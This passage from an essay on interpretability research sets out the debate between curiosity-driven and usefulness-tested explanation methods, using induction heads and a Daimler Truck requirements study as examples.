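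David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Some of Orgad and colleagues' own examples support this. Early work on language models identified induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. This finding later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of network. The work might have scored poorly on a strict test of usefulness at the time. But a few successes don't show how often exploratory research proves useful, since people seldom list the findings that were never used.

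The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues don't ask all research to be useful immediately, and Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize only methods that claim to help particular people, not work that mainly seeks scientific understanding. Both want researchers to test explanations on the tasks those explanations are meant to support. They still disagree, mostly about whether to begin with a definition or a practical result.

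An early study at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck shows why companies may need both. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners to write requirements for explanations in a real driver-assistance system. The participants had different ideas of what an explanation was, so they wrote vague requirements and later struggled to check whether a system met them. They might have found it easier to start from the driver's task, for instance by requiring that drivers who see the explanation ignore more false warnings without ignoring more real ones. That requirement would define what the explanation is for, and the company could test it.
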